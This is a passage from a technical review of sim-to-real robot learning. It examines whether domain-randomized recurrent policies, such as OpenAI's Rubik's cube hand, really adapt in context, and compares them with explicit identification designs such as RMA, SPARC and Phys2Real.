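ADR gives the policy a curriculum of gradually more varied environments and ends with wide randomization ranges. The most successful policies also trained for much longer than the others. The curriculum, the wide ranges, or the longer training could explain the results on the robot.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the curriculum by training new block-turning policies from scratch with fixed ranges, set to the widths that ADR had reached at its small, medium, large and XL stages. Every policy got the same training time. In simulation, the ADR policy improved much faster than all of them, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. Gradual widening therefore makes wide ranges practical to train on. The test doesn't show whether policies with fixed wide ranges would have caught up eventually, or how they would have done on the robot.

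The best evidence that the ranges themselves, rather than extra training, improved results on the robot is the comparison between manual randomization and ADR (large). The manual policy already averaged 42.5 out of 50 in simulation, so it had little left to learn from its own ranges, and more training would probably not have closed the gap on the robot. The comparison between the small, medium and large ADR stages is weaker evidence because they are snapshots of a single training run, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

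For the cube, training time seems to have mattered a lot. After two weeks, the ADR policy was hardly better than the manual one. Between ADR (XL) and ADR (XXL), mean successes rose from 17.8 to 26.8, although the ranges grew by only about 1 per cent on average. Such a small widening is unlikely to explain the increase. Longer training or other changes made along the way may explain it, but with only ten trials each, chance could also produce a difference this large.

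ADR made less difference to the vision models, which had no memory. On real images of the block, the average orientation error was 5.09° with ADR and 5.19° with manual ranges. This would fit the hypothesis that variety helps by teaching a policy to use its memory, but ADR also had less to improve because the manual ranges for vision still worked well on the new set-up.

Even if the wider ranges caused most of the gain in control, they may just have been more likely to include conditions like the real hand's, without teaching the policy to adapt.

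### A cheaper hand, and a cage of fingers

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) repeated the block task at NVIDIA with a four-fingered Allegro hand, which costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. The team tracked the block with cameras alone and trained an LSTM policy with ADR for 2.5 days on eight GPUs. Their version of ADR widened a parameter's range when the policy averaged more than 20 successes at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the average fell below 5. It also used a different step size for each parameter.

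They tested one ADR policy and one policy with manually tuned ranges on three different days, with ten trials a day. Over all 30 trials, the ADR policy averaged 25.1 successes (median 17) and the manual policy 12.2 (median 10). That is a twofold difference, where OpenAI had found a fivefold one. One would expect a smaller difference if outdated ranges had held back OpenAI's manual policy. The ADR policy also trained for nearly twice as long as the manual one.

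ADR widened some ranges far more than others. The block's friction started at 0.3 to 0.9 times its default and ended at 0.01 to 1.60 times, while the range for the stiffness of the hand's joints barely changed. Handa and colleagues noticed that their ADR policies tended to cage the block with the hand's fingers, which can hold it whether it is slippery or rough. This looks like hedging, because a policy can do it without sensing friction. Their best manual policy moved a little more smoothly and naturally, but the manual policies sometimes got stuck in positions from which the ADR policies could free themselves. The ADR policies may have done this by adapting, or because they had met more varied positions in training.

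Handa and colleagues also describe a weakness in ADR, which adjusts each range separately and ignores how parameters interact. A policy may handle high friction or long delays alone but not both together, and the final ranges can depend on which ones happened to widen first. Policies trained with the same randomization but different random starting points also behaved quite differently on the real hand, so OpenAI's comparisons, which mostly rest on one trained network per method, may partly reflect luck.

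### Ranges in recent work

Later researchers have kept the gradual widening more often than the ever-growing variety. In *ADEPT* (2026), ranges for physical parameters widen as the success rate passes a threshold, but only up to preset limits, such as 0.5 to 3 times the normal mass for objects. *Ego2Real* (2026) first identifies the real hand's properties and then randomizes the remaining error. Its training begins in weak gravity, and random pushes start once the policy is accurate enough.

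Other recent work on robot hands uses fixed ranges. *Beyond Binary* (2026) varies the mass of a peg only between 30 and 40 grams, and *DexMani* (2026), which trains a hand to rotate objects, randomizes appearance, camera position and sensor readings. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses broad ranges chosen without much tuning and leaves open whether narrower or wider ones would work better.

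ADR still requires people to decide which parameters to vary, where the ranges start, and which thresholds and step sizes to use. *DexSim2Real* (2026) says that DeXtreme needed extensive manual tuning, but overlooks that DeXtreme's best policies used ADR. Handa and colleagues do, however, acknowledge that their separate step sizes took extra tuning. *DexSim2Real* also mentions a newer alternative, DrEureka, in which a language model proposes the randomization ranges.

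Robot hands have since become more reliable with cubes. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that a real hand completed about 99 per cent of 300 attempted turns, and that their system solved all ten of the scrambled cubes it was given. These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the cubes were 2×2×2, which are simpler, and the hand could use a table to help it change its grip. A simpler version of their policy completed 79.7 per cent of turns. They raised that figure by describing the cube's shape relative to each fingertip and by training the network to predict how the hand and cube would interact next.

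## Did the Rubik's cube policy learn about its environment while it ran?

The robot results don't show whether the policy adapts or has learned a compromise that happens to suit the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues therefore returned to the simulator, where they could change the physics or the policy's memory mid-trial. They looked for signs of emergent meta-learning, which here means that the policy updates an estimate of how its environment responds to actions. This is implicit system identification, and it amounts to in-context adaptation only if the policy also acts on the estimate.

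### Interrupting a run of fifty flips

In each simulated trial, the policy's only task was to flip the whole cube until it had completed 50 flips or failed. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 trials and recorded how long each flip took and at which flip the failures occurred. If the policy learns during a trial, it should speed up over the first flips.

The policy did learn about its environment while it ran. Its first flip was the slowest, and over the next few it sped up by roughly 1.6 seconds, settling at about 4 seconds per flip. It also failed much more often early in a trial.

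In other trials, the researchers interrupted the policy after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in one of three ways.

The first was to reset the LSTM's recurrent state without changing the physics. Flip times rose sharply but stayed well below the time of the first flip, and almost no trials failed.

The second test redrew all the randomized physics but left the recurrent state alone, so the policy's memory no longer matched its environment. Flip times rose and then fell. More trials failed than after a memory wipe.

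The third was to disable a random joint of the hand. Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer. For comparison, the researchers ran trials with a joint broken from the start. In these, the policy became faster and more reliable throughout the 50 flips, but it never did as well as with an intact hand.

A second set of trials, with face rotations in place of flips, gave similar results.

### Trials that drop out

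The timing curves include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Without this rule, a policy could seem to learn when it doesn't.

Suppose a policy that never learns meets two kinds of environment equally often. In the easy ones, a flip takes 3 seconds and never fails. In the hard ones, it takes 5 seconds and fails one time in five. At the first flip, the average time is 4 seconds and 10 per cent of trials fail. By the eleventh, only about a tenth of the hard trials are still running, so the average time drops to 3.2 seconds and the failure rate to 2 per cent. Following the same trials from beginning to end removes this false improvement from the times.

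It can't do the same for the failure curves, which have to include the trials that failed. If the simulator redraws the physics after flip 10 in this example, half of the remaining trials get hard environments, so the failure rate jumps back to 10 per cent and then falls again without any learning. A broken joint could produce the same pattern if losing some joints is much worse than losing others. A memory wipe leaves the environments unchanged, and most of the trials in hard ones have already failed, so the failure rate stays low. The failure curves that Akkaya and colleagues describe therefore fit a policy that never adapts about as well as one that does, so the case for adaptation has to rest on the times.

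The researchers also had the impression that the real hand dropped the cube more often early in a trial, which they attributed to a lack of information about how the cube moves. They did not quantify this, but their list of trial results allows a rough check. In its ten trials with the cube, the best policy failed once within the first ten goals, six times between goals 11 and 25, and once later. With the block, four of its six failures came within the first 14 goals. Only the block results fit the impression, but there are too few failures to tell whether it is right. The cube's goals also came in a fixed order, so failures may have clustered in the middle because those goals were harder.

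### What the memory held

The first flip of a trial is slow for two possible reasons: the recurrent state is still blank, and the cube starts in a random and often awkward position. Wiping the policy's memory after ten flips, when the hand already holds the cube well, brings back only the blank state. The wipe slowed the policy much less than the start of a trial did, so a good part of the 1.6 seconds must have come from the better position of the cube and not from anything the policy had learned.

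The remaining slowdown shows that the policy used its memory for something. Not every recurrent network does. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set the recurrent state of walking controllers to zero in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*. The fragile controllers kept walking, which suggests they relied mostly on current sensor readings.

But a recurrent state holds more than estimates of friction or size. The cube policy received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, but not their velocities or its own earlier commands, so wiping its memory also erases its information about which way the cube is moving and which part of a movement it is carrying out. Akkaya and colleagues found traces of this information about movements when they plotted 1,024 memory units over a two-minute run. Groups of units became active together during particular movements,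 such as flipping the cube back towards the palm.

The policy can recover a velocity from two observations, which takes less than a tenth of a second, but if the cube slips in that time, the hand may need seconds to get it back into place. A cleaner test would wipe the network's hidden state and then feed the last second of observations back into the network before it acts again. This would restore the short-term information but not what the policy had learned earlier.

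Another variant of the test would keep the memory blank throughout. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) does this in 21 test episodes by setting the memory state to zero before every step. This measures how well a policy can do without memory, whereas a single wipe measures how fast it recovers.

A policy may also need only a very short memory to handle a broken joint. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a four-legged robot has to keep walking after a joint loses power. Giving the policy one past observation brought the largest improvement, and giving it up to six brought little more. Comparing two successive observations may be enough to detect that a leg isn't moving.

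The results for the hand with a joint broken from the start are harder to explain in this way. That hand kept getting faster over 50 flips, which take more than three minutes. The cube's starting position should matter only for the first few flips, and velocity estimates are available within the first second. Trials dropping out can't explain the improvement either, because the timing curve follows the same trials throughout. This slow improvement is the best evidence of adaptation in the experiments.

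The evidence from redrawing the physics is weaker because a control is missing. More trials failed after a redraw than after a memory wipe, and Akkaya and colleagues suggest this happened because the policy kept acting as if the old physics still held. But a redraw may also produce an environment that the policy can't handle at all, whereas a wipe leaves it in one where it has already managed ten flips. The redraw can also change the size of the cube while the hand is holding it.

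"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" reports no trials in which the simulator's physics were changed and the policy's memory was erased at the same moment. If outdated information hurts performance, a policy whose memory is erased when the physics change should do better than one that keeps its memory. If the memory only tracks movements, erasing it should make performance slightly worse.

### Reading the cube's size from the recurrent state

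Akkaya and colleagues also trained probes on the policy's recurrent state. Each probe had 64 hidden units and predicted, for example, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The researchers then tested the probes in new simulated environments.

At the first time step, the probes were little more accurate than guessing. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose to over 80 per cent for the cube's size but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for its mass, which may be no better than chance. The cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams, and the probe classified it as above or below about 90 grams. If the researchers drew masses uniformly from that range, as they describe, about 56 per cent of the cubes were above the threshold, so a probe that always predicted "heavier" would be right that often.

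Another probe sorted the cube's size into eight equal bins, each about 2 mm wide. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities p that it assigns to the bins:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{8}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If all eight bins are equally likely, the entropy H is 3 bits. Within five seconds, about the time of the first flip, H fell by about 0.9 bits, which is like narrowing the eight bins down to about four. It then levelled off at about 2 bits.

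Akkaya and colleagues interpret this plateau as a sign that their policies store only the information they need to act optimally. But they did not work out what information optimal behaviour requires, and the plateau could also reflect noisy sensors or the limits of the probe. They trained the probe only on states from 4.8 seconds into a run, so it may work less well on earlier and later states. And entropy measures the probe's confidence rather than its accuracy.

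A more serious problem, which also affected OpenAI's 2018 probe, is that the current fingertip positions already reveal a lot about the object's size. Accuracy may have risen because the fingers had touched the object by then, rather than because the policy had accumulated evidence. The researchers don't report a probe that received only the current observation either.

This problem affects many experiments with randomized physics. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measure how much knowing the hidden parameter would improve predictions of the next state. In one of their simulations, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a grid, and one can soon tell from the agent's position which way the wind has been pushing it. Taking this into account reduced the value of knowing the wind by 88 per cent. When the researchers moved the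 agent to a random place every ten steps, that value became about five times as high. They used random actions and trained no policies, so their figures don't carry over to a robot hand. But the position of a cube that has slid to one side of the palm could similarly provide information about friction.

### Do wider ranges lead to more stored information?

If varied training teaches a policy to identify its environment, then policies trained on wider ranges should store more information about it. Akkaya and colleagues tested this with four of their block-turning policies, not with the cube policy. They again used a probe to predict, 4.8 seconds into a run, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

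| Policy | Training time | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ADR (small) | 0.64 days | 68% |
| ADR (medium) | 4.37 days | 75% |
| ADR (large) | 13.76 days | 79% |
| ADR (XL) | months | 83% |

Accuracy rises with the width of the ranges, as predicted. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained longer, as in the robot tests. A policy that trained for months on narrow ranges might also have reached 83 per cent.

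The test itself may also get easier as the ranges widen. Suppose a probe can estimate the block's size from any policy's memory with a standard error of 3 mm. If blocks differ from the average by up to 3 mm, the estimate falls on the correct side of the average 68 per cent of the time. If they differ by up to 6 mm, it does so 80 per cent of the time, although the memory is no more precise. The ranges became more than three times as wide on average between the small and XL policies. Akkaya and colleagues don't specify whether they probed all four policies on the same blocks or each on its own range. The rise in accuracy would mean that the policies stored better estimates only if all four were probed on the same blocks.

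### Signs of hedging in the same policy

The poor results for mass suggest that the cube policy treated light and heavy cubes much alike. Akkaya and colleagues link this to how it moves the cube. The block policy tosses the block around, so it has to match its force to the weight, and its recurrent state contained more information about mass. The cube policy flips the cube more deliberately to keep the faces from slipping out of line, so the weight matters less.

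This is hedging only if a policy that knew the mass could flip light cubes faster without misaligning them. Otherwise it is invariance.

The broken-joint result is ambiguous in a similar way, because a hand with a broken joint may be slower however well the policy has identified the fault. A more telling result is that a policy whose joint broke partway through a trial never quite caught up with one whose joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the recurrent state may have become "locked in" to the intact hand. Their other explanation is that the policy whose joint was broken from the start had at least ten more flips to learn about the fault. Comparing the two policies at the same number of flips after the break would rule out this second explanation.

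The researchers disabled a random joint at each of the two interruptions. They don't specify whether the first joint started working again, so the interrupted hand may have had two broken joints from flip 30 on.

Some behaviour on the real robot looks like learning from failure. When a face would not turn, the policy often got stuck for a while, then changed its grip and succeeded another way. Memory of the failed attempts could explain this, but so could noise in the sensors or actions that eventually interrupted a repeated mistake. The hand also seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck for some time. The researchers suspect that the policy had "forgotten" how the cube behaves in a flip after observing a nearly motionless cube for several seconds, but the cube may also just have ended up in a worse position. They did not count how often the policy recovered after getting stuck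 or how often it then dropped the cube.

### Information that a policy stores but doesn't use

Probes also can't show whether stored information affects behaviour, and often it has little effect.

*STAGE* (2026) gives an example from robotics. Information about the target object can be read from the internal activity of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The researchers took 100 pairs of cases with different targets and copied the activity at one layer from one case into the other. If that information controlled the robot, its action should have moved towards the one for the new target. This happened in only 37 per cent of cases, and on average the action moved slightly further away. *STAGE* presents this as a preliminary check on a single layer, which can't show that the network ignores the information altogether.

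*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models that navigate a grid world. Information relevant to the task was often readable even when the agent acted badly. Editing the model's written reasoning strongly redirected its choices, while editing a related internal representation had much less effect.

### Transplanting a memory

Testing whether the policy uses the information it has stored requires changing that information and nothing else. Researchers usually do this with activation patching, in which they copy an internal state from one run into another and check whether the behaviour changes to match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends using pairs of runs that differ in a controlled way, and control trials that copy unrelated states.

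For the robot hand, the test could go like this. Let the policy complete ten flips with a slippery cube and ten with a rough one, several times each. Save the recurrent state at moments when hand and cube are in nearly the same position and moving in nearly the same way. Then interrupt a run with the slippery cube, replace its recurrent state, and let the policy continue. A policy that uses memory only to keep track of movement and a policy that adapts should then behave differently:

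| Replacement state | Memory only tracks movement | Memory also guides adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| From another run with a slippery cube | Little change | Little change |
| From a run with a rough cube | Little change | Wrong grip until new evidence corrects it |
| Blank | Brief disruption | Brief disruption, then a general-purpose grip until evidence arrives |

The first two rows matter most. Both replacement states contain the same kind of short-term information, so a difference in results must come from the information they contain about the cube. Wiping the state doesn't allow this comparison because it removes everything at once.

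*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on agents that navigate mazes. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it and attempts the same maze several times, keeping its memory between attempts while its weights stay fixed. It explores at first, but after a few attempts it repeats the same route as its recurrent state settles into a repeated cycle.

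The researchers identified the directions in the recurrent state that corresponded most closely to the agent's route. They then copied the state of an agent that had already adapted into another agent, keeping only those directions and randomizing the rest. The second agent skipped exploration, and the typical time to settle on the best route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When the researchers instead randomized only those directions, leaving most of the state intact, the whole advantage disappeared. So the agents used the stored information, which a probe could not have shown.

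The agents had stored a route through a maze, though, and the hand's policy would have to store something about physics. Physical parameters may be harder to transplant, because feedback from the cube can correct a wrong grip within moments. The maze agents' recurrent states also returned to their usual cycle soon after a disturbance. If the hand policy's memory recovers as quickly, a single transplant may have only a brief effect even if the policy depends on what it stored, so researchers would have to measure the first few actions as well as how long the whole flip takes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does something like this by measuring how far a transplant shifts a robot's planned path, with the same random noise in both runs.

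### Editing one parameter

A transplant replaces everything the policy has stored about its environment. A more precise test would change one quantity, for example by shifting the recurrent state until a probe's output changes from "small cube" to "large cube". If the policy uses this estimate of cube size, the fingers should open wider for the next grip. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

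*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) shows how exact such a test can be. It studies transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict sequences that two interacting agents produce. The researchers replaced the network's internal belief about one agent and left its belief about the other unchanged. They compared the new predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs, and with the predictions after control edits that should have no effect. They conclude that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and had not just memorized sequences. For a robot hand, an equivalent test would make the policy believe the cube is large, then compare its action with the one it takes when it really holds a large cube.

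Edits can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that they may change correlated quantities together or put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. The policy's estimate of the cube's size is bound to be correlated with how far apart the fingers are. An edit meant to change the size estimate may also change the policy's information about finger spacing, and the fingers would then open or close because of that instead. If an edit has no effect, the policy may hold the same information in more than one place.

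### The two missing curves

None of these internal tests would show how much adaptation improves performance. Measuring that requires comparing the policy's curves with those of a memoryless policy and an oracle. Akkaya and colleagues don't report either one in the main text or the appendices.

A memoryless policy would show how much flip times fall because the hand gets the cube into a better position, and how much they rise because a sudden change in the physics upsets the grip. If its times also rose and fell after each redraw, the redraw results would be weak evidence of learning. The oracle would show how much time learning could save. Suppose the oracle settled at 3.8 seconds per flip and the LSTM policy at 4. The LSTM policy would have achieved three quarters of the oracle's time savings over the memoryless policy if the memoryless policy needed 4.6 seconds, but none if it also needed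 4.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses a scale of this kind for a walking robot whose body or load changes. A policy that doesn't adapt scores 0 per cent and an oracle scores 100 per cent. But the non-adapting policy always receives the description of a standard robot, even when that description is wrong. A policy trained without any description might do better, so a high score may partly measure the harm done by wrong information. For the Rubik's cube hand, the fair baseline would be a memoryless network trained for just as long and on equally wide randomization ranges, so that it had the same chance to find a good compromise.

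## Is it better to build identification into the policy?

OpenAI gave its Rubik's cube policy a memory and a reward, but nothing in the training required the policy to learn to identify its environment. Many engineers prefer to train for identification directly. A simulator contains privileged information, meaning information that isn't available on the real robot, such as the true friction and mass of every environment it generates. Engineers can use this information to train part of the network to identify the environment.

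Researchers build identification into the policy mainly because memory is hard to train with reward alone. Reward shows how well a series of actions turned out, but not what the policy should have remembered. In Packer and colleagues' tests, recurrent networks often failed at tasks that memoryless networks could learn. By contrast, estimating friction from recent movements is ordinary supervised learning, with a correct answer for every example.

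### Giving the policy an estimate

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, split the problem between two networks. They first trained a "universal policy" that receives the true environment parameters μ along with the current state. They then trained a second network, φ, to estimate those parameters from the current state and the last three states and actions. During a run, the policy acts on the estimate:

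$$\hat\mu_t=\phi(x_{t-3},a_{t-3},\dots,x_{t-1},a_{t-1},x_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,\hat\mu_t)$$

The combination worked badly at first because φ had been trained only on runs where the policy received the true parameters. An early error in the estimate made the policy act wrongly, which produced movements that were not in φ's training data, so the next estimate was worse. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on φ's estimates, labelled those runs with the true parameters, and trained φ again. After a few rounds, the pair did almost as well as the universal policy with the true parameters.

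They tested this on four simulated tasks, including throwing a block of unknown mass to a set height. In another test, a one-legged hopper crossed a track where the friction changed partway. The estimate followed the change, and the hopper did better than one whose policy always received the original friction value. But they compared their design with ordinary domain randomization on only one task, balancing a double pendulum, and the policy trained that way had no memory. They also did not test their design on a real robot.

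### Passing on a compressed code

A walking robot can differ from its simulation in many ways at once. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-legged robot's environment with 17 numbers, covering the robot's payload, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the terrain. The method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), compresses these into a code z of eight numbers, and the robot estimates only the code.

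Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder E turns the parameters into the code, and the policy receives the code, the current state and its own previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together, so the code comes to contain whatever helps the policy earn reward. In the second phase, another network, φ, learns to predict the code from the last 50 states and actions, about half a second of walking:

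$$z=E(\mu),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z),\qquad \min_\phi\;\big\|\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},a_{t-50:t-1})-z\big\|^2$$

As in the earlier design, the training data come from runs in which the policy acts on the predicted code, even when it is wrong. The first phase took about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor, and the second took three hours. On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second, but φ runs only ten times a second, which a small onboard computer can handle.

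To test adaptation on the real robot, Kumar and colleagues poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed the oil in 90 per cent of runs. In a run they analysed, two numbers in the code changed when the feet began to slip, and the robot soon returned to roughly its normal rhythm, with somewhat higher knee torque. The code kept its new values while the surface remained slippery. This is better evidence of adaptation than a probe on a recurrent state, because the code is an input that the policy learned to use.

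RMA is a form of teacher-student training, in which a teacher with privileged information sets the target and a student learns to match it using only what the real robot can observe. Margolis and colleagues trained their sprinting robot this way. In RMA the student copies only the teacher's code and keeps the teacher's policy, while in some other versions it copies the teacher's actions as well.

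More recently, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) merged the two phases by training teacher and student at the same time. SPARC regularly copies the teacher's weights into the student, except for the network that reads the history. The student controls the simulated robot or car during training, so both networks learn from situations that the student's errors lead to. Engineers no longer have to decide when the teacher is good enough to freeze, and they can continue training indefinitely. The disadvantage is that the student has to predict a code that keeps changing.

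### How the designs compare with plain randomization

If an adaptive design outscores a baseline that has no memory, the result shows how much worse hedging performs than adapting. It does not show that domain randomization fails to produce adaptation. Testing that requires a baseline that has memory and trains only on reward, like the recurrent policy of Peng and colleagues.

Grooten and colleagues tested both kinds of baseline in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. They trained on about 400 cars and kept about 100 of the most unusual ones for testing. One baseline received only the current observation, and another also received a window of recent observations and actions, with no separate identification module. The oracle received the car's specifications. The score was the lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, or 2 if the car never finished a lap.

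On the training cars, the baseline with a history recovered 0.56, 0.55 and 0.68 of the oracle's advantage on the three tracks. RMA and SPARC were slower than even the memoryless policy on all three. On two of the tracks, the oracle was less than 1 per cent faster than the memoryless policy, so identifying the car helped very little there, and small errors in the estimated code could easily outweigh that benefit.

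SPARC did better on the unusual cars. On the Grand Valley track, it finished laps with 98 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent for the memoryless policy and 93 per cent for the policy with a history. It had the best average lap time on two of the three tracks, although on one of these its lead over the policy with a history was negligible (1.1199 against 1.1204). The oracle finished with only 91 per cent of the unusual cars on Grand Valley and was slower than the memoryless policy there, so no meaningful share can be computed. The oracle may not have learned to handle unfamiliar specifications.

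*Phys2Real* provides a test on a real robot. Wang and colleagues had an arm push a T-shaped block to a target position and orientation. They moved the block's centre of mass by attaching a metal weight near the top or the bottom of the T. Their policy receives an estimate of the centre of mass from two sources. Ten networks estimate it from the last ten observations and actions, and GPT-5 guesses it from photographs of the block. The system weights each estimate θ by the inverse of its squared uncertainty σ:

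$$\hat\theta=\frac{\theta_{\text{photo}}/\sigma_{\text{photo}}^2+\theta_{\text{history}}/\sigma_{\text{history}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{photo}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{history}}^2}$$

For example, if the photographs give an estimate of 4 cm with an uncertainty of 1.4 cm and the history gives 7 cm with an uncertainty of 2.8 cm, the estimate from the photographs gets four times the weight and the combined estimate is 4.6 cm.

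With the weight at the top, the combined policy succeeded in 12 of 21 trials, compared with 5 for plain domain randomization and 19 for an oracle, so it recovered half of the oracle's advantage. A version that used only the history succeeded in 3 trials, no better than plain randomization. With the weight at the bottom, the history-only version and plain randomization each succeeded in 19 of 24 trials, while the combined policy succeeded in all 24. The plain randomization baseline doesn't appear to have had a history among its inputs, so the gain over it measures how much hedging reduces success. Much of that gain came from the photographs, which supply information before the robot touches anything.

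Wang and colleagues also report that their system pushed a hammer into place about 14 per cent faster than plain randomization did. Both methods succeeded in all 15 trials, and times varied so much from trial to trial that chance could easily explain the difference.

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to train the network that identifies the environment. The network can learn to estimate the true parameters, to produce a code that helps another network predict the next state, or to produce a code that directly improves the policy's own training objective. The baseline was a memoryless policy trained with plain domain randomization, and the paper leaves a comparison with recurrent policies to future work.

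On a simulated pendulum, hedging reduced return much more when the pendulum's length varied than when only its mass did. The memoryless policy's average return was −348 when length varied, against −160 for the oracle. When only mass varied, the averages were −175 and −148. When length, mass and gravity all varied, the best adaptive policy matched the oracle to within the noise.

They then had a real arm push a box across different surfaces. When only mass and friction varied, the baseline succeeded in 69 per cent of trials on the robot, and the policy whose code predicts the next state succeeded in 78 per cent. It is hard to attribute this gain to knowledge of mass and friction, because in simulation an oracle that received those values had almost exactly the same return as the baseline (−286 against −287). The history may have helped the policy adjust to other differences between the robot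 and the simulator.

Knowing the centre of mass mattered more. When the centre of mass also varied, the oracle succeeded in 95 per cent of simulated episodes and the baseline in 68 per cent. On the real robot, the baseline succeeded 32 per cent of the time and the policy with the predictive code 48 per cent. The policy that estimated the true parameters succeeded 33 per cent of the time and had a lower return than the baseline. The third method averaged 31 per cent, partly because one of its three training runs failed, but its best run reached 63 per cent, the highest of all.

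In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) added explicit identification to an algorithm that already had memory. Their main baseline, DreamerV2, learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains a policy on imagined runs in that model. PrivilegedDreamer adds an LSTM that estimates the hidden parameters, and passes the estimates to both the model and the policy. Over five simulated tasks, it averaged 669 points, compared with 473 for DreamerV2.

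The difference was largest where the reward depended on the hidden parameter. In one task, a robot arm has to move heavy objects left and light ones right. PrivilegedDreamer scored 555 and DreamerV2 scored 168. For a simulated walker on ground of unknown friction, PrivilegedDreamer scored 766 and DreamerV2 scored 716.

Supervision alone didn't produce the improvement. When Byrd and colleagues trained DreamerV2's existing memory to contain the parameter, the average was 442, and it was 473 when they also gave the policy the resulting estimate. The improvement appeared only with the separate estimator, which typically came within 5 per cent of the true value after a few steps. So a general-purpose memory doesn't always learn to identify the environment well, even with supervision.

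But each method trained for only 2 million steps, while RMA's first phase originally used 1.2 billion. DreamerV2 might have caught up with more training, and the short run probably held back RMA, which averaged 369. On a ball-throwing task, SAC, a standard algorithm without memory, beat all the others. Byrd and colleagues tested no oracle, so these results don't show how much of the possible gain PrivilegedDreamer achieved.

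The original RMA experiments provide enough data, at least in simulation, to calculate how much of the oracle's advantage over domain randomization was recovered by RMA. The domain randomization baseline received the current state and the previous action, but no earlier history. It succeeded in 62.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 73.5 per cent for RMA and 76.2 per cent for the oracle. RMA therefore recovered 80 per cent of the oracle's advantage over the baseline in success rate, and 98 per cent of its advantage in average forward reward.

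On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA's own policy without its adaptation module. The second comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the policy had learned to depend on the code that the module supplies. In simulation, the policy without the module succeeded in 52.1 per cent of episodes, well below the rate for a policy trained to hedge.

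The table shows how much the results vary by task and design. It uses the memoryless policy that each team trained, which may not be the best possible.

| Task and measure | Adaptive design | Memoryless | Adaptive | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing on the Nürburgring, relative lap time (lower is better) | History as direct input | 1.020 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.55 |
| | SPARC | 1.020 | 1.025 | 0.980 | −0.13 |
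| Pushing a top-weighted block, real success | Estimate from history | 24% | 14% | 90% | −0.14 |
| | Estimate from history and photographs | 24% | 57% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Pendulum with three varying parameters, return | Estimate of true parameters | −575 | −420 | −384 | 0.81 |
| | Code trained on the policy's objective | −575 | −382 | −384 | 1.01 |
| Pushing a box with varying centre of mass, simulated success | Estimate of true parameters | 68% | 67% | 95% | −0.04 |
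| | Code that predicts the next state | 68% | 78% | 95% | 0.37 |
| Walking, simulated success | Estimate of true parameters | 62.4% | 56.5% | 76.2% | −0.43 |
| | RMA | 62.4% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 0.80 |

A negative share means that the policy would have done better by hedging. Several designs had negative shares, because a policy that acts on a wrong estimate can do worse than one with no estimate.

### Different parameters, same motion

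Estimating the true parameters may be impossible even with perfect sensors and a perfect network. When a robot pushes a box across a table at a slow, steady speed, the box resists with a force equal to its friction coefficient times its mass times gravity. A 1 kg box with a coefficient of 0.2 and a 0.25 kg box with a coefficient of 0.8 both resist with about 2 newtons, so their steady motion is identical. The two parameters are unidentifiable because the data determine only their product.

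If both boxes are equally likely, a network that minimizes squared error will output the averages, a mass of 0.625 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.5. Each average is a sensible guess on its own, but a box with both values would resist with about 3.1 newtons, which doesn't fit the evidence. A policy that acts on this estimate pushes more than 50 per cent too hard.

The robot can keep pushing steadily without knowing which box it has, so a code that contained only the product would be enough. Kumar and colleagues make this argument for RMA, whose code has to lead to the right action but doesn't have to describe the environment correctly. In their simulations, a version that estimated all 17 parameters succeeded less often than the memoryless baseline, although it earned slightly more forward reward.

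Compression doesn't guarantee that the code is identifiable, though. RMA's encoder receives the true parameters, and nothing in its training penalizes it for giving the two boxes different codes. If it did so, the student would have to predict a difference it can't observe.

The methods of Iannotta and colleagues handle this in different ways. A network trained to predict the true parameters must estimate values that the motion may not reveal. A code trained to predict the next state doesn't need those values, but it may contain details that don't matter for the task. Training the code on the policy's objective favours information useful for acting, but the feedback is less direct, which may be why one of those training runs failed. The mass and friction of both example boxes fall within the ranges used in their pushing experiment, so unidentifiable parameters may help explain why estimating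 the true values worked poorly there.

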